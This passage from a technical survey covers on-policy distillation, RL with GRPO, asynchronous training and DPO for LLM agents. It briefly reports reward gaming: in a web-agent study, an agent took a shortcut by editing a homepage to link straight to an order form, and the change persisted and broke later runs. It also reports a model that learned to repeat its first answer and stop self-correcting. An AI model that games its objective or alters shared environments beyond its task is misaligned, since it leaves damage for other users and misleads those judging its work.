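The collapse may depend on the setup. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* used students of the same two sizes and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Plain on-policy distillation raised the average success rate from 1.6% to 11.3% for one student and from 6.6% to 16.1% for the other. The drop in the teacher's probabilities at later turns, described earlier, shrank only slightly between steps 100 and 200 of training.

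Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend in their TurnOPD study. In ALFWorld, the reverse KL per token in the deepest third of the turns was only 31% to 42% of its value in the shallowest third. At most turns it was also lower in failed runs than in successful ones, although failed runs should need more correction. They suggest that a failing agent often repeats itself, which makes the next token easy for both models to predict. If a share λ of the next-token probability is forced by the context in this way, then

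measured KL ≤ (1 − λ) · KL of the remaining free choice

With λ = 0.9, a disagreement of 1.0 about what to do next appears as at most 0.1. On multi-step search questions, failed runs had higher KL than successful ones, but mostly in the early turns.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. The teacher's average negative log-probability on the student's text equals the reverse KL plus the student's entropy, so it can rise with the entropy while the KL stays level. This can't explain the rising KL that Wang and colleagues measured, but they used different models and added up the divergence differently.

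*State-OPD* (2026) directly tests whether student histories mislead the teacher. The researchers stopped students in the middle of ALFWorld runs and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The teacher saw either the full history or only the actions and observations, without the student's earlier reasoning. The table gives the teacher's success rate from states that a 4-billion-parameter student had reached.

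| Turn at which the teacher took over | Full history | Without the student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| 11–20 | 18.0% | 21.1% |
| 21–30 | 10.2% | 30.5% |

Each row rests on only 32 states with four attempts at each, and the 95% confidence interval for the last difference runs from 5 to 37 points. Even so, the result suggests that much of the teacher's trouble late in a run comes from reading the student's reasoning, since the room and the objects were the same in both conditions. With the full history, the KL fell at later turns, as in the TurnOPD study, but it rose when the reasoning was hidden. The student's reasoning seems to pull the teacher's predictions towards the student's, so the two models agree more at the turns where the teacher is less able to help.

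### Repairs that change the states

Some fixes keep the student out of long, confused histories until it has improved. Wang and colleagues use a curriculum that gradually increases how many turns the student takes. In one version, the student is limited to one turn at first, and the limit rises by one every two training steps. In the other, the teacher takes most of the turns in a run that it is known to complete, and the student finishes the run. The student's part then grows until it covers the whole task.

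With a 3-billion-parameter student and a teacher trained on ALFWorld by RL, plain on-policy distillation reached 60.5% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 25.4% for SFT. The two curricula reached 70.9% and 79.2%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student had collapsed to an average of 0.2% across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. It recovered to between 18% and 19%. The average for a 4-billion-parameter student, which had not collapsed, rose only from 27.6% to between 27.9% and 29.5%, depending on the schedule.

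Guided-OPD, the method in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance*, splits the turns within a run between the teacher and the student. At the start of training, the teacher takes every turn. Its share then falls smoothly, reaching zero after 80% of the training steps, and the student acts alone for the rest. The student learns from its own turns with reverse KL. It learns from the teacher's turns with forward KL, so that it picks up options it wouldn't have tried. The table shows average success rates over the same three benchmarks.

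| Student | Plain on-policy distillation | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 21.1% | 25.4% |

The gains depended on withdrawing the teacher. When the teacher took a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of the turns, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate was 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% respectively, no better than with plain distillation. The student's score for partial progress rose with the teacher's share, so it was apparently learning to start tasks well but not to finish them alone. Swapping the two kinds of KL divergence also cut the success rate, from 19.9% to 15.5%.

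### Repairs that change the supervision

Other repairs change how much each turn counts in the loss and leave the student's runs as they are. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a turn full weight if the environment rejects the action, for example because a tool call fails. Otherwise the teacher reads the turn and its result and chooses a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how badly the turn needs correcting. The method multiplies this weight by the average probability of the teacher's most likely token, which measures the teacher's confidence, and then rescales the loss to its usual size.

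With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, SAGE-OPD succeeded on 70.2% of tasks in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, compared with 61.9% for plain distillation. Judging each turn requires an extra teacher query, so the researchers also gave plain distillation two runs per task instead of one, which raised its success rate to 64.9%. The remaining gap is only seven of the 134 test tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, SAGE-OPD scored 73.9%, slightly below plain distillation's 74.9%, while using its turn weights without the confidence measure gave 79.1%. With the smaller teacher, gains on other benchmarks were small, from 4.7% to 6.7% on ScienceWorld and from 30.1% to 30.8% on search questions.

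The teacher's confidence may be a poor guide. As the TurnOPD study points out, a teacher can be very sure of the next token because the student is stuck in a loop. In plain distillation on ALFWorld, the deepest third of the turns supplied only about 4% of the total loss, because few runs got that far and the KL there was low. TurnOPD stops runs early when later turns add little, and gradually moves towards weighting every turn equally. With it, a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 83.0% to 86.3%, and training took 1.9 hours instead of 4.4. Early stopping accounted for nearly all of the time saved but did not raise the success rate, so that gain came from the new weights.

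In State-OPD, the teacher scores each turn using a history that includes the task, actions and observations but leaves out the student's reasoning. The student still sees its full history. The method also samples several extra responses at the states where the student is least certain. For a 4-billion-parameter student, average success in familiar and unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms rose from 32.4% to 44.6%. Hiding the reasoning produced most of this gain, raising success to 41.7% without the extra samples. After a failed action, the student repeated it at least eight more times in 0.07% of cases, compared with 4.3% under plain distillation. However, the method had almost no effect on ScienceWorld, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained only 1.9 points on average.

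*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several more repairs. One gives the teacher control for a while after the student fails. Another returns to the last safe state and has the teacher continue from there.

### How well the repairs hold up

Each of these methods did well in the study that introduced it but less well in later comparisons. The table shows the change in a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate, in points, relative to plain on-policy distillation.

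| Repair | In its own study | In the *State-OPD* comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TCOD, short runs first | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Guided-OPD | +4.2 | −0.9 |
| TurnOPD | +0.4 (ALFWorld only) | −1.0 |
| State-OPD | +5.7 | – |

*State-OPD* reports only one training run per method, and its developers may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, Guided-OPD did gain 1.5 points in the same comparison. More groups have tested TCOD. In the TurnOPD study, TCOD trailed plain distillation on ALFWorld after the same number of training steps, although it was faster. In the SAGE-OPD study, it beat plain distillation in unfamiliar rooms for only one of four pairs of models. In the Guided-OPD study, it was ahead on average at all three student sizes. TCOD's most reliable benefits seem to be shorter training and protection against collapse.

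All of these students had 7 billion parameters or fewer and worked in text simulations or on search questions. Plain on-policy distillation also beat SFT in Li and colleagues' coding comparison, which suggests that the method can help with longer and more realistic tasks.

### What the laboratories report

Several developers of much larger models adopted on-policy distillation in 2026, mainly to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning followed by RL. It then combined these experts through on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. This step entirely replaced the RL stage that had mixed the different areas in the previous version.

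The skills that developers merge this way include agent skills. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists five experts, including one for software engineering agents and one for command-line work. The model's developers chose distillation because averaging the experts' weights, or fine-tuning on one area after another, tended to improve one skill at the expense of another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an expert in reasoning and agent tasks with one trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists and cites exposure bias as the reason for not using SFT.

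Laboratories also use the method to restore lost skills. *GLM-5* (2026) describes several RL stages in a row, each of which could erode earlier skills. In the final stage, the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints on the tasks they were trained for. Thinking Machines had tried this on a small scale. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, while the model kept its knowledge of the documents.

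The developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that scoring only the sampled token makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training, so DeepSeek compares the two models over the whole vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the sampled token, although the software supports the full comparison. Motif 3's developers also turned off the environment's grading during this stage, so the student's success at a task had no direct effect on the loss.

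Teachers may be more reliable in these mergers than in the small-student experiments. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), for example, the specialists all start from the student's own checkpoint and have the same size and vocabulary as the student. The researchers check how many of the teacher's most likely next tokens are also among the student's, because a teacher that favours quite different tokens is harder to learn from. A specialist that began as a copy of the student should usually pass this check, but a 32-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student may not.

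Many laboratories have adopted the method, which suggests that it works at scale, but adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. DeepSeek, for instance, describes its distillation stage but gives no score for the RL stage that distillation replaced. Distillation also did not remove the need for RL, which DeepSeek had already used to train the specialists.

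## The view that agents should learn from rewards on their own attempts

Expert corrections and distillation need a teacher that is good at the task. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score an attempt, such as a set of tests. As in on-policy distillation, the model trains on states it reaches itself. If it opens the wrong file, backs out in a way that no expert demonstrated and still fixes the bug, the reward makes that recovery more likely. Because the score comes from the task, no teacher's ability limits what the model can learn.

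### The policy gradient for a whole attempt

The probability of a trajectory τ is the product of the model's choices and the environment's replies:

P(τ) = P(s₁) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), multiplied over t = 1 to T

RL tries to maximise J, the average reward R(τ) over the attempts that the model makes. Changing the weights changes how often each trajectory occurs. Taking the logarithm of P(τ) turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out, as they did for the log loss. This gives the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

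∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R(τ) − b) ]

The baseline b is any number that doesn't depend on the attempt's actions. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged but reduces the noise. The difference, R(τ) − b, is called the advantage. A developer can estimate the expression by running the agent, without a model of how the terminal or website works.

The simple distillation recipe did not penalize the student for opening the worse of two similar files. With RL, if the student fails more often after opening that file than after opening the other, that choice has a negative advantage on average.

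### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO uses the group's average reward as b and divides the difference between each reward and b by the group's standard deviation, as in Golubev and colleagues' training. Suppose an agent attempts a bug eight times and passes the tests twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

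| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Comparing attempts helps separate useful actions from useless ones. If all eight attempts include the same pointless search, the search's advantages add up to zero. If the search appears in one success and five failures, its advantages add up to about −1.15, so it becomes less likely.

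As the first and last rows show, a group with eight failures or eight successes contributes nothing to training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups. They are common when a task is very hard or very easy for the agent. An agent with a 1% chance of success fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, and one with a 90% chance succeeds in all eight 43% of the time. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, found that removing these groups from the training batch helped in most of their settings.

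### How the states change during training

As training goes on, successful routes take up a growing share of the attempts, and the states along them become more common. The routes that the model already uses often tend to grow fastest. Suppose the model chooses among whole routes with a softmax, and route i has probability pᵢ, reward Rᵢ and an adjustable score zᵢ. The policy gradient for that score is

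pᵢ · (Rᵢ − J)

If two routes both fix the bug, but the model takes the first 10% of the time and the second 1%, the first route's score initially grows ten times as fast. As the second route falls further behind, the model may go many updates without sampling it, and random fluctuations can eliminate it.

An agent doesn't learn directly from states it never reaches in its own attempts. If it never opens a project's changelog, for example, it gets no reward for using the information there. Training on other states may still change what the agent would do in the states it never reached, because it uses the same weights in all of them, but training doesn't measure whether that change is an improvement.

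### Does RL only reweight what the base model can do?

These dynamics raise the question of whether RL can teach a model anything it couldn't already do. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while an RL-trained version always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50% of the problems and the base model solves 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the trained model still solves 50%.

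Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than their base models on one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points when each model had 128 attempts per problem. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' reasoning, which suggests that RL had mostly increased the frequency of solutions that the base models could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems that a student model could solve.

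With so many attempts, a model may guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. But every task called for a single answer, and Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over several turns might overcome the limit.

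Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a theoretical version of the argument. Many RL methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting point p₀, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of such training is

q(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp( R(τ) / β )

For a task with a reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), or about 148 when β = 0.2. A success rate of 1% then becomes 60%, a rate of one in a million becomes only about 0.015%, and a trajectory with zero probability stays at zero.

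A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu focus on "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget. They say that RL elicits a capability when it makes a rare behaviour common, but that creating one requires changing what the model can reach, for example through search, tools or new information. They apply the same test to SFT, which can create a capability if its demonstrations come from a better source.

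This is a conceptual argument with no experiments. Its formula describes training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Vattikonda and colleagues trained without that penalty, as many recent projects do, so their model could move further. The argument also allows that agents could be different, because the environment's replies contain information that the model didn't have.

### Replies from work on agents

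Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the pass@k test with an agent that could search a small set of documents up to five times. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with RL and another with SFT on the same 200 questions. They then gave the base model and both trained copies 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions of this two-search type. The base model solved 77 of them at least once, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73. On mathematics problems without tools, the model solved 84 both before and after RL.

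The RL model gained five questions over the base model and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference from SFT is stronger, since the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model never did, and the reverse happened only once. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the agent's own exploration. But they built the SFT demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, so the format or quality of those demonstrations could also explain the result. They also found that RL mainly favoured search strategies the base model already used and improved how the agent combined what it found.

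*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models on a grid game, multi-turn programming, tool calls and database queries as the number of attempts grew.

Their explanation partly reconciles the two sides. On command-line tasks, the base model assigned the RL model's individual commands only slightly lower probability than its own, but the RL model's complete trajectories were much more probable under the RL model than under the base model. The comparison isn't exact, because the trajectory figures include the model's reasoning and the command figures don't. A model's own samples also tend to be more probable under that model. Still, small changes at each step can add up to a large change over a task, so a base model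 that can take each action may almost never complete the whole task until RL makes those actions more likely. If a task needs 20 correct actions and the model gets each right half the time, it completes about one attempt in a million. If RL raises the chance to 90% per action, it completes about 12% of attempts.

Cai and colleagues address solutions that the model never reaches. For five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they measured which math problems each could solve within 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The choice of problems for RL may account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that RL can build on a very small amount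 of outside help.

### Dividing compute between demonstrations and rewards

Starting with SFT helps because the model then succeeds on at least some of its attempts. Vattikonda and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use websites, first with SFT on a 70-billion-parameter teacher's successful runs and then with GRPO. They used 1,370 training configurations to study how to split the computing budget between the two stages. The table gives success rates on new instances of the training tasks, which come from MiniWoB++ (short web tasks) and WorkArena (longer office tasks).

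| Training | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| RL only | 43.5% | 8.0% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 28.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 35.4% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 36.0% |

RL alone did nothing for WorkArena, where the starting model rarely succeeded. After SFT, it added 12 points on MiniWoB++ and 7 on WorkArena. Switching to RL early, though not immediately, was the most efficient choice. On MiniWoB++ tasks that were absent from training, the combination matched the best SFT result with about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11, counting the teacher's discarded runs. (An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.)

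Even the combined training left 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks completely unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues blame the teacher's limits and the lack of successful attempts that could be rewarded. Some agents also found shortcuts. When asked to order hardware, one agent edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form instead of going through the catalogue. The change persisted after the attempt, so later agents started from a page they hadn't seen, and some failed because of it.

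Research on mathematics and science questions supports different advice about when to switch from SFT to RL. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends continuing SFT until it stops helping. Switching early led to larger gains from RL but lower final scores (51.0 against 57.0 on GPQA-Diamond). This study aimed for the highest final score, whereas the earlier one looked for the most efficient way to reach a given score. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that strong SFT followed by only 50 steps of RL beat two methods that mix demonstrations into RL, using 41% to 55% of their computation.

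Training on demonstrations very unlike a model's own text can do harm that later RL doesn't always undo. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that SFT followed by RL did worse than RL alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell at the start of SFT, recovered as the model adapted to the expert's style, and then declined as it overfitted. They propose running SFT and RL together and gradually reducing the weight of the demonstrations.

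### Learning to correct mistakes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the clearest cases for training on a model's own mistakes. The researchers asked Google's Gemini models to answer a problem, then check and revise the answer, without telling them whether the first answer was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of mathematics problems right at first but only 41.4% after revision, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

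The researchers first tried SFT on examples that paired a wrong answer from the original model with a correct one. As training went on, the trained model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. A programming test showed the same problem. After SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as the 60.6% it repaired after training with the RL method described below. But when it revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the RL-trained model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

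Ordinary RL removed the mismatch, but the model learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it. On the training problems, this earned as much reward as learning to correct mistakes. Once the model stopped changing its answers, it no longer produced corrections that RL could reinforce.

Their method, SCoRe, discourages this collapse in two stages. The first stage trains the model to get the second answer right, while a strong penalty keeps its first answer close to the original model's so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus of α · (r₂ − r₁) to the second answer's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second answer's total reward is then 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

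| Training for mathematics | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SFT on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| RL on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe with fine-tuning on successes as its second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% |

The test had 500 problems, so leaving out the bonus meant only nine fewer correct answers. The last row adds to Lauffer and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a student's own successes helps much less than one might expect.

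Zhu and colleagues found that for agents, which can read error messages, ordinary multi-turn RL improved recovery without a special bonus. They compared the 4-billion-parameter model's next actions before and after RL, starting from identical states. The RL model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the programming states and 42.8% of the grid-game states. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From these error states, the RL model finished 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the games, while the base model finished 22.9% and 38.6%.

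The quality scores for single actions have limits. In the grid game, the score assumes that the agent plays perfectly afterwards, which it can't do, and in programming, a step that helps to locate a bug may not make any more tests pass. But a reliance on recovery would also explain why the RL models needed many turns. The next table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

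| Task | Base, quarter | RL, quarter | Mixed limits, quarter | Base, all | RL, all | Mixed limits, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Programming | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Tool calls | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

Ordinary GRPO added 7 to 20 points when all turns were available, but it did worse than no training when turns were scarce. In the mixed version, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left. This removed the loss at short limits without lowering scores at full length. A model that has to finish quickly has less time to repair careless actions, so it gets less reward for them. This matters most for actions that can't be undone.

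### When the attempts come from an older policy

The policy gradient assumes that the current model produced the attempts, but large training systems rarely meet this condition exactly. Developers often make several updates from one batch, and by the second update the model has already changed. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρₜ = π_current(aₜ | sₜ) / π_sampling(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio is 1 if the two policies agree. GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio and limits how much a large change in the ratio can add to the objective.

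Asynchronous training widens the gap. Some attempts take far longer than others, so many systems keep updating the model on some machines while others are still generating attempts with older weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the resulting lag into updates made while the model is generating an attempt and those made while the finished attempt waits in a queue. On mathematics tasks, allowing more lag slowed early learning.

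The size of the lag varies between systems. In the system that *Laminar* (2025) describes, the model had usually been updated fewer than three times by the time an attempt was finished. *GAC* (2026) tested larger lags and reports that plain GRPO degraded steadily as the lag grew and collapsed at 32 updates. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a lag of 16, two methods designed for old data scored 4 to 5 points below fully synchronised training. GAC's own method, which adjusts the gradients, reached 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronised training.

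The learning rate matters as much as the number of updates, because it determines how far each update moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, refreshed the sampling model's weights once every S updates. For Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so quadrupling S required cutting the learning rate to about a quarter. Among runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A run may therefore still collapse after a long period of rising rewards.

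Discarding slow attempts reduces the lag but changes which states the model trains on. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that time limits can favour shorter responses. For an agent, the discarded attempts may include many in which it made a mistake and spent extra turns repairing it.

### When two programs disagree about the same policy

Attempts can be off-policy even when the weights are up to date. Most systems generate text with one program and compute the updates with another, and small differences in rounding and the order of operations give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing a standard generation program with one that matches the training program exactly. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward on training problems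 reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard program, but reached 0.753 with the matched one. The final scores on a set of competition problems were 0.067 with the standard program and 0.534 with the matched one.

The average difference between the two programs was small, but for a few tokens in a batch the log-probabilities differed by almost 1, so the probabilities differed by a factor of up to 2.7. In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage during the first ten updates, compared with none when the matched program was used.

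*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. Developers can reweight tokens by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, capping extreme values, or leave out unreliable tokens. They can also use a number format with smaller rounding errors, or make both programs perform exactly the same operations.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reweighting each token by its ratio adjusts the probability of that token given the text so far, but not the probability of having reached that text, which is the agent's state. Correcting the state as well would mean multiplying the ratios for all the earlier tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about 2.7. Some of the errors cancel out in practice, but the product still becomes less stable as the history grows, so the correction is hardest to apply to agents with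 long histories.

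## Preference optimisation with fixed or fresh comparisons

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons showing which of two outputs is better. This helps with summaries and helpful replies, which no test can score the way tests score a bug fix for reinforcement learning, because comparing two outputs is often easier than scoring one. The comparisons can be a fixed set or newly made from the current model's outputs.

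### How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. A reward model first learns to predict which outputs people prefer. RL then raises the predicted reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reduced this to one stage. For a prompt x and an output y, the ideal result of the RL stage is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

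r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. The loss for a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ is then

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

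DPO's gradient pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response y⁺ and pushes down that of the rejected response y⁻ with equal weight. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

### Why probability can go to outputs outside the pair

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other outputs.

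Suppose an agent has opened the wrong file and has three possible actions. The training data rank reading further above editing the file and never include the third action. Suppose also that the model assigns editing the position −1, reading 0 and the third action +1, and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(w · position). Training can change only w, which starts at 0. The table uses β = 1.

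| w | Edit (rejected) | Read (preferred) | Third action (not in the data) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Raising w widens the gap between reading and editing, so the loss keeps falling, but most of the probability goes to the third action. The agent has learned something useful if that action is going back to the folder listing, but has got worse if it is submitting an empty patch, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

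*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with the same structure and tests both outcomes in simulations. When 100 outputs shared 16 features, DPO raised the probability of the best output, which was absent from the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred outputs in the data. When each of 500 outputs had its own parameter, DPO still moved probability to unseen outputs, but without any information about which of them were good.

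Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred output's probability. They reproduced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" also became much less likely to write "Yes", but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

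Their explanation is that the update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two outputs. If the outputs are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something unrelated or opposite. In one experiment, preference training meant to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar outputs prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term for the preferred output.

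### The case for fixed comparisons

With a fixed dataset, a developer can check the pairs before training, reuse them for several models, and train without generating any text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods often need a person or a reward model to judge new outputs throughout training, which can be expensive. It describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of pairs from the current model before training and mixes it with older data.

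Fixed data can also be good enough. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on answer length. When the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already produced often, fresher samples made little difference. DPO on fixed pairs also did about as well as simple fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

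Pairs from several models may have another advantage. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of preferred answers on a dataset that often paired models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but lowered it on a dataset where one small model had written both answers. The two experiments also trained models of different sizes, so the pairs may not be the only cause. But the result fits Razin and colleagues' finding about similar pairs, and it suggests a risk for fresh comparisons, since two samples from the same model are often alike.

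DPO's derivation assumes some connection between the data and the model. Rafailov and colleagues prefer to sample the comparison pairs from the reference model. If another model wrote the pairs, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs to reduce the mismatch.

### What the fixed data must cover

Song and colleagues study how large this mismatch can be before DPO loses its guarantee. They compare two conditions on the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), assuming that the reference model produced the data:

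- Global coverage: the ratio is at most C_glo for every possible policy π.
- Local coverage: the ratio is at most C_loc for every policy whose reverse KL from the reference model stays below a set limit.

Global coverage is very hard to satisfy because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that always writes the same ten-token text. If the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.01, C_glo must be at least 10²⁰. Local coverage excludes this policy if the policy lies outside the limit.

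DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's outputs are bounded. In DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's outputs, the gap from the best policy is at most proportional to C_glo · √ε for DPO and C_loc · √ε for RLHF.

The following example, based on their proof, shows how DPO can fail without global coverage. The reference model never writes the third output.

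| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

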